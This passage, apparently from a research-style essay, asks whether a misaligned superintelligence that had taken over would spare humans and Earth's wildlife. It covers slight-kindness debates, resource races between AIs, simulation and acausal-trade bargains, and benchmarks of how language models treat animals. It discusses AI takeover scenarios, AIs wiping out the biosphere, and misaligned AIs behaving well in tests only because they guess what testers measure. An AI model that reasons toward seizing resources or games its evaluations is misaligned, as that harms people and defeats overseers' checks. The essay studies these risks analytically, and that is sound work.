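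If people stayed on the living Earth, the AI might also want to stop them from building a rival. Shulman expected that several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with the person's own body. If they instead used a thousand times as much as the body does, guarding eight billion people would take 8×10¹⁴ watts, or about two trillionths of the Sun's output. The guards' computers would then have to be in space, because that much heat on the ground would warm Earth by about half a degree before climate feedbacks.

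The table's estimate of the delay for stored nature is less certain than it looks. People are mostly easy to find, but a full survey of species might take years. The survey would delay the AI only if the AI held back its industry until the survey was complete, and an AI that cared very little might record only what it found in time.

*Epistle to the Successor*, a letter asking a future AI to spare Earth, suggests that preserving the biosphere might take fewer resources than destroying it and rebuilding it later. That seems doubtful for a patient AI that keeps good records. Rebuilding would take a great deal of energy, but the AI would use it after its probes had left, when losing even a year of the Sun's whole output would matter little to it. Preservation has to happen early, when delay matters most. An AI with a slight interest in ecosystems might therefore be satisfied with destroying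 the biosphere and rebuilding it later, which would be a catastrophe for the ecosystems that exist now.

### When a tiny share stops being tiny

A billionth of the reachable universe is still about 20 galaxies. In a discussion of Greenblatt's estimates, one commenter argued that an AI that cares slightly about something won't necessarily devote a small share of its resources to it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than filling 1 percent of the pantry with apples. Likewise, an AI that would always rather have another galaxy than a living Earth would never give up a galaxy to keep Earth alive, however many it already had.

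Greenblatt replied that he meant a willingness to give up about a billionth of one's resources, even after learning how much that billionth could achieve. He thinks this is a fairly natural kind of caring, since even rather utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. He agreed that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not keep people alive. The small amount of resources needed therefore matters only to an AI that weighs it as a share of its total, or one that values each additional galaxy less than the last.

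Impatience could also make sparing the biosphere a much greater sacrifice for an AI. Greenblatt gives the example of an AI that would lose more than one part in a million of what it values if it were delayed by a month now. That amounts to discounting the future by about 0.001 percent a year, which is hardly impatient by human standards. An AI that discounted at 1 percent would lose 1 percent of everything it valued by waiting a year, more than 50 million times the share it would lose in galaxies. It would also care very little about other galaxies, because even light takes 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large one. Almost everything it wanted would be in or near the solar system, and Earth would be a valuable part of that.

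Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because much of what they want would have lost its value by the time they succeeded, and because they would be more willing to accept deals from humans. But this doesn't help the biosphere if an impatient AI does take over.

Rival AIs could destroy the biosphere even if all of them were patient, because any one of them could end up with a much larger share of resources by growing a few days faster than the others. As a group, they would gain almost nothing if they all sped up by a few days. Christiano considers this kind of competition the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. The table shows what would happen to an AI that paused its growth to spare Earth while an equal rival kept growing.

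| Time to double | Size relative to rival after a month's pause | Size relative to rival after a year's pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 94% | 50% |
| 6 weeks | about 60% | about 0.25% |

The delay loses the AIs jointly one part in 65 billion, but it could leave one of them two-fifths weaker. Soares didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI would probably gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, races are a smaller danger to the biosphere, and its survival depends more on what the winner wants.

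Competing AIs could also agree to hold back. A commenter in a later discussion thought it would be surprising if superintelligences never learned to coordinate well enough to avoid wasting what they were competing for. The worry was that they might learn too late, after competition had favoured AIs that devoted nothing to weaker creatures. Greenblatt answered that an AI could compete just as hard and be kind later, as long as the race didn't meanwhile make kindness take more resources than it could spare. He was fairly optimistic that AIs would coordinate before industry was boiling the oceans.

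That would be too late for wildlife. An agreement would have to start limiting industry on the ground by about the sixth or seventh doubling. It would at least be easier to check than many other agreements, since each AI could measure Earth's heat from orbit and see who was cheating.

An AI that was still weak would face similar pressure. While it was confined to Earth, it might lose power before it could reach other galaxies. On Binder's doubling times, six doublings would take about six years longer without fossil fuels than with them. A secure and patient AI would lose only about a billionth of its reachable resources by waiting that long. But if an AI faced a 1 percent chance each year of being overthrown by humans or a rival, waiting six years would reduce its expected gains by nearly 6 percent. Industry is therefore most dangerous to Earth when the AI can build quickly but is not yet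 confident that it can keep power.

Finally, an AI might want something from Earth in particular. Christiano mentions one that wants to turn this planet into a giant data centre. For such an AI, no amount of resources elsewhere could replace Earth. An AI trained to increase Earth's economic output might have a goal of this kind. But a goal about Earth could also favour nature, if training somehow left the AI wanting to protect it.

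Greenblatt thinks there is about a 20 percent chance that a slight wish to keep people alive would not be enough, for reasons including impatience and races. The chance should be higher for the biosphere, because protecting it takes longer and has to start sooner.

### The cost of thinking about it

In the later discussion of whether AIs might be slightly kind, one commenter argued that working out how much sunlight to spare would probably use more resources than the sunlight was worth to an AI. Kindness would also be most burdensome at the start, when humanity was largest compared with the AI. The AI would never really finish thinking about it, because the presence of people would complicate its plans and even the design of its hardware and software. It would have to calculate quantities that it could otherwise treat as zero, and simple symmetrical designs would no longer work.

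Deciding what to do about Earth seems to require very few resources. Suppose an AI used as much power as humanity does today and devoted a millionth of it, 20 megawatts, to the decision. Over a year, that would add up to the energy it uses in about 30 seconds. It is harder to estimate how much sparing Earth would complicate the AI's plans, but not every plan would have to be affected. Keeping industry off most of Earth could be a fairly simple rule, and in other galaxies the AI could ignore Earth altogether.

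Greenblatt takes the problem of tiny priorities more seriously. He observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job of acting on very small wishes that need few resources but are unrelated to the rest of their work, partly because arranging anything takes effort. He thinks AIs running a huge industrial expansion might be better placed to act on such wishes, so it is plausible but unlikely that they would care slightly about keeping people alive and never get around to it. They would have less time to save wildlife. If factories doubled every year, the heat they produced would already have killed the wildlife by the time an AI that delayed for a decade considered the question.

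## Would an AI care slightly, and would that care reach wild nature?

Sparing the biosphere would take so small a share of a patient AI's resources that even a very weak wish to keep it might be enough. Christiano thinks a misaligned AI could easily have such a wish, while Soares and Yudkowsky think it very unlikely. Their debate was about humans, however, and an AI could care enough about people to keep them alive without caring about wild nature.

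### Many small preferences

Christiano uses "kindness" narrowly to mean giving some weight to what existing weaker creatures want, and he measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend helping them. He thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth. He took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90 percent sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. Humans are the only intelligent minds anyone has been able to examine, so he found it strange to be that confident that AIs would be a million times less kind.

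In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano lists things that people would collectively spend more than a trillionth of their resources on, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

He also expects training to leave an AI with a jumble of preferences, as evolution did with humans, and a larger jumble is more likely to contain something kind. Suppose an AI has 1,000 separate preferences, each with one chance in a thousand of being kind. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one preference is kind is:

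1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

That preference would need only a millionth of the average weight to direct a billionth of the AI's resources. These numbers are invented, and it is generous to assume that the preferences are independent, because the same training process produces them all. Whatever stops one from being kind may stop the rest.

Christiano doubts that training would remove such a small preference, since it would hardly affect the AI's performance. He finds one counterargument fairly convincing. Evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were not very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter, and a smart enough system might learn to do without kindness. But he thinks this would happen only if kindness made the AI do worse in training.

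Small preferences can also be hostile, and Christiano accepts that these would be just as decisive as kind ones. An AI that slightly disliked disorder, or slightly objected to animals eating one another, might get rid of the biosphere for that reason alone. A stronger interest in the same creatures can also outweigh a slight kindness toward them. One of Christiano's critics pointed out that people devote some resources to animal rights and far more to eating animals.

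### Training on human text

Companies train today's language models to imitate human writing and then adjust them using people's ratings of their answers, so an AI built the same way would not be a random pick from all possible minds. Christiano argues that this training gives models at least as many routes to slight kindness as humans had, because they imitate people who are known to be kind and training rewards them for being kind, or at least appearing so.

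Human writing contains every degree of kindness, though. One sceptic in the discussion observed that both Gandhi and Hitler had millions of ordinary followers, and that people's concern for those outside their own group can easily fall to zero. Most people, most of the time, don't count wild animals as part of their group. Someone else doubted that a model's kind words come from a preference for kindness. Even if they do, companies also train models to complete tasks, and that training could erode that preference.

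Whether a misaligned AI would care even slightly about living things depends largely on how alignment fails. If the AI ends up with a distorted version of what its makers wanted, it might keep some concern for living things. If it has an unrelated goal and behaves well only until it is powerful, it may have no such concern. People who expect the first kind of failure tend to agree with Christiano, and people who expect the second tend to agree with Soares and Yudkowsky.

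### Is human kindness an accident?

Soares explains his doubts in *Niceness is unnatural*. Kindness helped our ancestors form alliances and so have more children, but a creature can also be a good ally because it has a record of honesty or because others can see what it is thinking. Even creatures that come to share their allies' goals could differ in many details, such as how long their patience lasts and how they deal with cheats. Soares expects that a mind very different in these details would not be kind in any sense people would recognise.

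He also suspects that empathy depends on a shortcut in the brain. Humans may model other people with the same machinery they use for themselves, so imagining someone else's pain is itself painful. If an AI has nothing like pain, or represents humans very differently from itself, the same training would not produce empathy. If this is right, wild animals are worse off than people, because even human empathy weakens as creatures become less like us, and most animals are insects, worms and other small invertebrates.

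Soares's last reason concerns reflection, the process by which an AI examines its conflicting goals and revises them. For example, training might make an AI kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. When it notices the inconsistency, it could extend its kindness to people it can't see, or decide the kindness was a quirk and remove it. He thinks small differences in how an AI settles such conflicts could lead to very different behaviour.

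Yudkowsky lists about ten accidents of human history that made people kind, among them the need to trade favours and the influence of religion. Christiano thinks this list weakens Yudkowsky's argument. If ten unrelated things each made humans a little kinder, then other minds will probably have their own mix of causes, and the totals should tend to average out. A single rare cause would be better evidence that humans are exceptional. Christiano accepts that such doubts could lower the probability of a slightly kind AI to 50 percent or somewhat less, but not to nearly zero.

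Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, thought the idea of kindness would stop making sense to an AI as it got smarter. He compared it to belief in gods. Someone from an earlier age might have been shocked that people today do nothing for the spirits that make plants grow, but this isn't cruelty, because people no longer think the spirits exist. An AI might likewise conclude that "existing weak agents" is a muddled category. Greenblatt replied that, by this reasoning, humans who thought for long enough would let humanity die out in favour of something better, which he found implausible.

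If Habryka is right, the problem is worse for nature than for people, who are fairly clearly separate individuals and can say what they want. It is much less clear whether the ant or the colony is the creature that matters, or what it would mean to respect the wishes of a coral reef.

Soares concludes that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that survives reflection, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. That is a good reason to think nobody can deliberately guarantee slight kindness, but it doesn't make accidental kindness improbable. Christiano is relying on kindness arising by accident, as it did in humans through evolution. The exchange shifted Soares's view slightly, and he came to think there might be at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that a misaligned AI would keep the existing humans and warp them into something it preferred, instead of killing them.

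### Improved out of existence

An AI that cared about living things might still prefer altered versions of them to the ones that exist. Soares thinks this is moderately likely for humans, and he counts it as killing everyone.

He doubts that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He says he might pay $5 to give all the fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understand friendship. Another contributor observed that people love dogs but often want them to be more obedient and less messy, and that some people would like to make every animal vegetarian.

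Sparing Earth would take few of an AI's resources, but that would not protect the biosphere from an AI that preferred a different one. An AI that had set aside a billionth of its resources for living things would be choosing between the present Earth and a version it liked better, rather than between Earth and another galaxy, and both versions might fit within that share.

Christiano answered that people who try to help a creature and find that it hates the help will usually try something else. He thought an ordinary person would ask the creatures what they wanted, learn that they didn't want to be murdered, and leave them alive. But he was describing how humans might treat an alien species that could communicate clearly and had preferences about as coherent as our own. A vole can show that it dislikes being picked up, but it can't object to a plan for redesigning its descendants, and a peat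 bog can't object to anything. Consultation would therefore protect wild nature from replacement far less than it would protect people.

Another suggestion in the same debate was that the simplest form of kindness is strict non-intervention, in which the AI sets aside some resources for a creature and its surroundings and leaves them undisturbed. This suits a wilderness better because the AI doesn't have to identify any preferences to satisfy. It would still have to decide how much of the surroundings to include, since a forest left alone inside a swarm of solar collectors would get no sunlight.

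The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, explains why only some forms of caring lead to replacing existing creatures. "Clippy" is an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. Carlsmith notes that a strict utilitarian with enough power would be just as deadly, because the atoms in any living body could produce more pleasure in some other arrangement. Both value a pattern that existing creatures are unlikely to fit well. Niceness, as he describes it, gives direct weight to what existing creatures want and respects the boundaries of what is theirs. Someone who woke up in a peaceful civilisation of paperclip-makers should mostly leave them alone, even if they were wasting their planet.

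An AI that respected Earth's inhabitants could leave the planet alone even if it didn't think that was an especially good use of a planet. Carlsmith asks whether wild animals have rights to their territory but doesn't answer. He tentatively guesses that whether a creature deserves this kind of respect depends on its agency, its mental sophistication and whether it could have been a partner in cooperation under other circumstances. Elephants and crows might qualify, but beetles probably wouldn't, and forests would matter only as homes for creatures that qualify.

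He also accepts that preventing serious harm can justify crossing a boundary, as when the authorities rescue an abused child from its parents' house. An AI that saw predation as serious harm might feel free to intervene throughout the living world.

### Ecosystems, species or animals?

Conservationists already face conflicts between protecting species and sparing individual animals. In New Zealand they kill large numbers of rats, stoats and possums to save native bird species. Natural reproduction involves a similar conflict. A female cod can release millions of eggs in a season, yet in a stable population only about two of her lifetime's offspring survive to breed. Someone who values cod as a species can be content with that, but someone who cares about each young fish may find it appalling.

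An AI's slight care could be for any of these things, and the consequences for Earth would be very different.

| What the AI cares about | What it would probably do | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Ecosystems that run themselves | Keep the climate and sunlight steady and let predators, parasites and famine take their course | Earth left intact |
| The survival of species | Keep enough of each to breed, wherever that is easiest | Reserves or enclosed habitats |
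| The diversity of life as information | Sequence, scan and store it | Stored genomes, scans or simulations |
| Animals alive at the time | Shelter and feed them, with no need for them to breed | Reserves that empty as the animals die |
| Less suffering | Redesign wild animals' lives or end them | An altered Earth, or nothing |
| What people want | Keep whatever nature people ask for, within its budget | Depends on the people |

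Christiano's kind of care is closest to the fourth row, since it concerns the wishes of creatures that already exist. Taken literally, it would not preserve nature for long. Most insects would be gone within a year or so, and the last surviving animals might be Greenland sharks, which can live for centuries. The AI might count breeding among the things an animal wants, but then it would have to decide what to do about the offspring, most of which die young in the wild.

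Care for species could leave the world nearly as empty. There are about 11,000 bird species, so keeping 1,000 birds of each would preserve about 11 million, or about one in 4,500 of the roughly 50 billion wild birds alive today.

Only the wish in the first row clearly requires an open, living planet, and it would also need the most resources. An AI that cared slightly and vaguely about "nature" might choose whichever of these wishes was easiest to satisfy.

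Nature's best hope may be an AI that keeps some care for human wishes. Companies train AIs to give people what they want, and most people want whales and rainforests to exist. Such an AI could preserve nature because people asked for it, even if it didn't care about nature itself. But if its wish to please people were weak, it might set aside only enough resources to feed and house them. It might also give them convincing artificial forests if they couldn't tell the difference or didn't mind.

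### What language models say about animals

Researchers can test systems that companies have trained on human text and feedback, though they can't test a superintelligence. The first AnimalHarmBench, described in Faunalytics' *Assessing Artificial Intelligence For Animal Welfare Biases*, combined 50 categories of animal with 50 question templates, covering subjects from farming to wildlife management. Three AI models judged the answers. Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* was a redesign that scored the quality of a model's moral reasoning about animals, and its developers later renamed it ANIMA. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), ANIMA has 26 questions covering 13 ethical dimensions.

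The major models in the published results scored between 0.650 and 0.704 out of 1. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from 0.555 to 0.723, above all of the major models, after training on only 3,000 artificial documents about compassion. That makes concern for animals look easy to add, though a test of 26 questions can't show how deep that concern is.

Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, gave 17 models 1,003 statements that treat animals as less important because of their species. A typical one praised the softness of a pigskin jacket. On average, the models recognised 86 percent of the statements as speciesist but called only 34 percent morally wrong. They condemned fur most often, at 49 percent, followed by hunting at 38 percent and meat at 28 percent. These judgments roughly follow Western opinion, as one would expect from systems that learn from Western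 writing. Newer and more capable models were not consistently more critical.

There is less evidence on whether AI models seem to care about nature than on whether they seem to care about animals. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) asked 31 models questions from a regular German survey of environmental attitudes and compared their answers with those of 2,552 adults. Nineteen models scored higher than the average German both on emotional concern for the environment and on how they thought about it, and only four scored lower on both. But the models' answers shifted when the researchers assigned them a role, such as chief financial officer, or when the user claimed to have one.

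The survey's questions are also largely about the environment as a place for people to live, such as one about the conditions we are leaving to future generations. A model could give the greenest possible answers and still have no view on whether a forest should survive on a planet without people.

### What they do when sparing an animal has a price

A model can agree that animals matter without giving anything up, so its answers to questions are weak evidence about its priorities. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested what models would give up. Each of nine models drove two tractors in a simulated farm game to harvest maize. Whenever an animal blocked the route, the tractor stopped and the model had to choose between driving over it without using extra fuel and going around it, which usually took two units of fuel. In one example, the tractor started with 208 units.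 No tractor ran out of fuel. All nine models avoided nearly every rock, so they understood the controls.

One version of the instructions listed harvest, teamwork and morality as the things the models would be scored on, without defining morality. The other version left out morality. The table shows how often eight of the models drove over the animal. The ninth, Claude Sonnet 5, did so in 17.8 percent of encounters under the version that included morality, but its run under the other version was not comparable.

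| Model | Told to be moral | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Most of the models spared the animals when told to be moral, so they could evidently recognize that a moral driver would do so. Without that instruction, they hardly ever did, even though sparing animals had little effect on the harvest. When told to be moral, GPT-5.6 Terra drove over only three animals in 712 encounters and still harvested more of its own crop than any other model.

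Two units out of 208 is about 1 percent of the fuel. An agent that would give up only a billionth of its resources for animals should refuse to use that much, so these deaths don't rule out the faint kindness in Christiano's argument. The cases where going around the animal used no extra fuel, about 22 percent of the total, are a fairer test because even the faintest preference should have been enough. Some models still drove over animals in these cases. From their messages, they seem to have done so casually, with no sign of cruelty.

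The effect of the moral instruction was also fragile. Adding four lines about how the tractor worked, none of which mentioned animals, raised Sonnet 5's rate from about 3 percent to 18 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from about 4 percent to 39 percent. With those lines, Gemini reasoned more like a driver following the machine's rules. An AI in charge of a vast industrial expansion would presumably spend most of its time thinking about how the machines work.

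All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, by between 0.6 and 24.5 percentage points. If the models had no preference, all nine results would point the same way only about four times in a thousand. The models even drove over boars more often than pigs. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models were partly protecting the farmer's property. In *Speciesism in AI*, by contrast, models asked to write freely tended to justify harm to farmed animals but refused to justify harm to other animals. The two studies group animals differently, but together they suggest that a model's sympathy for wild animals in writing may not carry over to its decisions.

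*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as travel agents. The customers asked for an exciting local experience and didn't mention animals. An agent picking at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, did so 64.7 percent of the time, and the worst two did so 19 percent of the time. The researchers had made the harmful option the closest match to each request, so scoring below chance partly reflects obedience to the customer. When the instructions said the company cared about people, animals and places, the models' scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points.

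The models' choices also seemed to depend on how much of the public discussion of an activity was about animal welfare. They avoided the harmful option 83 percent of the time when the request was for swimming with dolphins in Hawaii, but only 1 percent of the time when it was for a marine park in Orlando. The test had only 13 scenarios, so the pattern is suggestive at best. If it holds more widely, AIs may pick up concern for animals that have had decades of campaigns, such as whales and elephants, but not for those that have had none, such as soil mites.

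### Rules about animals, and how long they last

Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first among models for compassion toward animals, whereas the previous version, Opus 4.5, had ranked last. Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the character and conduct the company wants from its models, includes an explicit instruction about not harming non-human animals, and the ranking's creators credit this instruction for the change. Their explanation is plausible, but the two versions probably differed in other ways as well. The creators also worry that such rules teach a model to follow instructions about animals without understanding why their welfare matters.

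Later training can weaken values a model learned earlier. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) examines models that had learned compassionate values partway through training. Further training in helpfulness lowered scores on an English test of moral reasoning by 25.5 percentage points, though the effect disappeared when the test also included Malay and Hindi. Conversation can also shift a model's position. *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?* tested seven leading models in 1,088 conversations in which a simulated user argued against concern for animals over several turns. Four of the seven changed places in the ranking when the researchers included the later turns.

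Neither the encouraging nor the discouraging results transfer directly to a misaligned superintelligence. Such an AI would by definition have goals that its makers would reject, so a company's success in teaching an earlier model to spare pigs doesn't guarantee that the lesson would survive whatever made the later one misaligned. In the discouraging results, the tractor drivers were doing a job for someone else under a scoring system that mostly rewarded maize. After a takeover nobody would be scoring the AI, and its own preferences might then show for the first time.

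Good behaviour in a test can also be strategic. When Brazilek and colleagues told two models that the treatment of animals would affect their score, both drove over fewer than 1 percent of the animals. A misaligned AI that guessed what its testers were measuring could do the same. In the travel study, another AI model checked 3,120 transcripts for signs that the agents knew they were in a test and found none. But an AI capable of taking over the world would presumably be better at hiding what it knew.

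The tests also leave out the replacement problem. The tractor drivers could only swerve around a boar or crush it, whereas a superintelligence could also replace it, or any other creature on Earth, with a tamer one that stayed out of the way.

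## Could aliens or the fear of being in a simulation protect Earth?

An AI that didn't care about living things might still keep some of them if it expected something in return. It might meet aliens who would trade for the survivors, or strike a bargain with agents it could never contact by predicting what they would do. It might also suspect that its world was a simulation and behave well in case someone was judging it. These ideas were developed mainly to consider whether humans would survive. The prospects for wild nature depend on what the aliens, distant agents or simulators would want.

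### Selling survivors to aliens

Soares allows that a misaligned AI might sell scans of human brains to aliens, and he thinks friendly buyers might give the scanned people somewhere to live. He doesn't consider this a trade by humanity, which would have nothing left to offer and would depend on the aliens' kindness. Other aliens might want the scans for other purposes, so he expects the results to be strange rather than pleasant. Greenblatt pointed out that kind buyers might not have to outbid the rest, because an AI can sell copies of the same scan to everyone.

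In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) reasons that aliens who spread through space are probably at least 100 million light years away, since nearer ones would already have reached Earth. If they and the AI both expanded at almost the speed of light, they would meet in about 50 million years. Most animal species last only a few million years, so even an untouched Earth would have lost nearly all of today's species by then. An AI that wanted to sell those species to the aliens would need an archive of them, which its probes could carry.

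Aliens who wanted a living planet with an unbroken history of evolution could get it only if the AI had kept Earth. But the AI's probes would be selling it 50 million light years away, where telescopes would show Earth roughly as it was when the probes left. The buyers would have to trust the AI or wait tens of millions of years to check that it had kept Earth.

### Bargains without contact

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on its prediction of the other. A standard thought experiment shows how a prediction can replace a contract. A driver who is very good at reading people finds a man stranded in the desert. She will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her once they arrive. He could then leave without paying, but if he were the sort of person who would do that, she would have left him in the desert, so he does better by being someone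 who pays.

The version that might save Earth usually relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch. In some branches, humans may build a superintelligence that shares their values. Those humans could then use a few planets for whatever a misaligned AI in another branch wants (paperclips, in the usual example), on condition that it spares the people there. The two sides couldn't communicate, but each might work out what the other would do. Some contributors to the debate think the bargain would work even if the other worlds were possible but didn't exist.

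Soares argued in a 2022 essay that decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things. An AI can reason well about bargains without being friendly. If such an AI played a game against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, it would cheat the rock, because the rock would do the same thing either way. It would spare Earth only if it expected to get more of what it wanted by doing so, which requires someone whose decision to reward it depends on whether it spares Earth.

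### Matolcsi's test

Simulations could make the offer easier for an AI to understand. The idea goes back at least to 2007, when Rolf Nelson raised it on an online message board, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* mentions it briefly. Matolcsi thought earlier critics had answered only weak versions, so he set out a detailed proposal:

1. In worlds where humanity succeeds at alignment, it spreads through much of the universe and runs many simulations of civilisations about to build advanced AI.
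2. In some of these simulations, a misaligned AI takes over. To pass the test, it must prevent rival AIs but otherwise leave people unharmed.
3. It must then change its own code so that it and its successors let humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes much more intelligent or tries to find out whether its world is real.
4. If it passes, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe, on condition that it doesn't torture anyone there. If it fails, they stop it, and the most it can expect is a computer to run on.

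A misaligned AI in the real world would face the same choice without knowing that it was real. After changing its code to bind itself to spare humanity, it could conquer the rest of the universe. As its territory grew, it would become more confident that nobody was simulating it, but it would still be bound to spare humanity.

Soares argues that an AI would know when it had reached the real world, because the real world contains far more computing power than any simulation its makers could run. It could look for problems that take enormous computing power to solve, or watch how a stock market full of real people reacted to its trades. Matolcsi accepts this for simulations built by present-day humans. But the simulators he imagines would control galaxies and have superintelligent help, and they would need to fool only a young AI. They could interfere with its senses, or surround real planets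 where life is evolving with a screen of false stars.

### When would restraint pay?

Let p be the chance, in the AI's view, that it is in such a simulation, R the reward for passing, and C the cost of sparing Earth if the world is real. Restraint pays if:

p × R > (1 − p) × C

With a reward of ten planets and a loss of one, p has to be more than 1/11, or about 9 percent. This assumes that the AI values ten planets ten times as much as one and gets nothing worthwhile from a simulated universe.

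The AI's estimate of p should depend on how often humans succeed. Suppose they do so in a share q of real worlds, a misaligned AI takes over in the rest, and each successful world runs n simulations. There are then qn simulated AIs for every 1 − q real ones, and the condition becomes:

q × n × R > (1 − q) × C

Here n × R is the total reward that each successful civilisation gives out. A million simulations with a reward of ten planets each have the same effect as one with a reward of ten million. Soares therefore thinks the number of simulations makes no difference in itself, since an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible will compare totals whichever copy it is. Matolcsi agreed about such AIs, but he would still run many simulations because the first AI to take over might reason less rigorously and give more weight to the odds of being in a simulation.

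One planet would also be too little to compensate the AI. Matolcsi recognises that delay would also lose it distant galaxies, at Ord's rate of about one part in five billion a year. If aliens were expanding from 100 million light years away, they would take territory that the AI could have reached first. He puts the total loss at no more than one part in 100 million a year. Using volume, as in the earlier calculation of lost galaxies, gives about three times as much. He thinks people could easily set aside one part in ten million of their future resources to make up for this loss.

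The table shows how often humans would have to succeed for the deal to be worthwhile, given that payment. The eight-year delay from protecting the biosphere is the earlier estimate, which assumes that factories double every year.

| Delay caused by sparing Earth | Success needed with no aliens nearby | Success needed with aliens 100 million light years away |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.015% of worlds | 2.4% of worlds |
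| One year | 0.18% of worlds | 23% of worlds |
| Eight years | 1.4% of worlds | 71% of worlds |

A month might be long enough to move people into shelters, so a modest reward could save them even if humans rarely succeeded. Saving the biosphere would take a larger reward or a higher success rate. The difference would be smaller if the AI had to wait anyway. Matolcsi suggests that a careful AI would want to be sure it could control its successors before launching probes, and that it could meanwhile build its industry on Mars.

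### How rare are the worlds that could pay?

Soares had raised his main objection before the proposal appeared. Someone who gives humanity a 20 percent chance of solving alignment need not believe that humans succeed in 20 percent of quantum branches. The difficulty of the problem may already have settled the outcome, even though the forecaster doesn't know what it is. If success would now take 75 lucky coin tosses, it would happen in about one branch in 4×10²². Humans in that branch could trade away everything they owned and still struggle to get one star for the branches that failed.

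His argument needs far fewer than 75 lucky tosses. By the table's figures, ten would make success too rare to make up for a year's delay, even with no aliens nearby, and seven would be too many for an eight-year delay.

Matolcsi replied that small accidents change history more than this, by affecting whether wars start, who falls ill and which children are born. If chance could hardly affect the outcome, Soares's own work on AI safety could hardly affect it either. Greenblatt supposed, for example, that Soares's existence lowers the risk of takeover by one part in ten billion. Since a little quantum randomness decades ago determined whether his parents had him or a different child, the chance of success must vary by at least about that much between branches.

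This is a good answer to the figure of 75 tosses, but it doesn't make the deal workable. If humans succeeded in only one branch in ten billion, handing over everything they had would compensate for only about half a year's delay. Greenblatt acknowledged that odds like these would make trade difficult.

Soares explained that he meant the figure to apply to people who could already hear the AI's factories coming. His best guess was that saving a doomed Earth in 2024 would still take more than 75 tosses, though he had not thought about it carefully. Counting from 50 years earlier, he thought 75 would very likely be enough, because so many different people could have been born. But humans in branches that separated long ago would have many more failed worlds to rescue, and less reason to care about this one in particular.

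He also doubted that distant survivors could identify the right AIs to reward. They might invent countless plausible civilisations that never existed and spread their rewards among them. He compared the problem to looking at gas that has filled a room and trying to work out exactly how it was once squeezed into a corner. Matolcsi answered that the survivors' simulations could get details wrong as long as the AIs inside couldn't tell them from reality. The survivors also wouldn't need to guess a particular AI's goal, because if they sampled goals in roughly the proportions in which real AIs have them, each goal would receive its share of the rewards.

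After a long argument, Matolcsi proposed a bet that a panel of judges would decide, and Soares conceded the point while they were settling the terms. Simulators could watch real alien species in their own territory and step in when one was about to launch a misaligned AI. That would give them a sample of AIs that really exist, and an AI that couldn't rule out being in such a sample should accept the offer. Soares still thinks this amounts to a roundabout sale to local aliens, who could instead reveal themselves and buy the survivors without any deception.

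### Would the winners pay, and would the AI listen?

Even a successful humanity might have other uses for its planets. Soares guesses that one large flourishing universe is worth more than twice as much as one half the size, so a successful humanity would lose value by trading part of its universe for survivors elsewhere. Matolcsi accepts that someone who only adds up happiness should refuse the trade, since it gives up several planets to save one. But he thinks many people would gladly give up resources to save families like their own, and a small minority could supply enough for the whole scheme. He finds it odd to warn parents that AI will kill their children while refusing to promise a billionth of the future to prevent it.

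Others doubted that anyone could make such a promise. One commenter compared it to a child's vow to spend all his adult money on comics and action figures. Matolcsi thought the child might keep the vow if it covered only one part in 100 million of his wealth. He weakened his own commitment after others warned him about blackmail between distant agents. He now promises to argue for the scheme and help fund it if humanity succeeds and he is alive to see it, unless a serious new objection has come up.

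An AI could also treat the offer as a threat. Soares argues that a rational agent won't give in to threats, because giving in invites more. Matolcsi says he is offering a reward, and that even an AI that failed the test would usually be better off for having existed. Soares thinks the reward argument works for an AI that wants things in the outside world, if the reward is large enough. For an AI that cares only about the experiences of all its copies, the simulations are still a threat, since their purpose is to give it worse experiences if it doesn't cooperate.

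Matolcsi originally hoped that an AI concerned only with its own survival might hand over the universe in return for protection. He later thought this unlikely, because other simulators could make competing demands. The AI could also run its own simulations after taking over and reward young AIs that ignored humans. He answered that most of the resources would go to the rewards, and that few others offering rewards would care as much about Earth as humans do.

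He takes more seriously the possibility that the AI would dismiss the argument that unseen beings might be judging it. Some people who are shrewd about power would never give up a real planet because of such an argument, and an AI might be like them. Dismissing it could be a mistake by the AI's own standards, but Earth would still be destroyed.

### Insurance between civilisations

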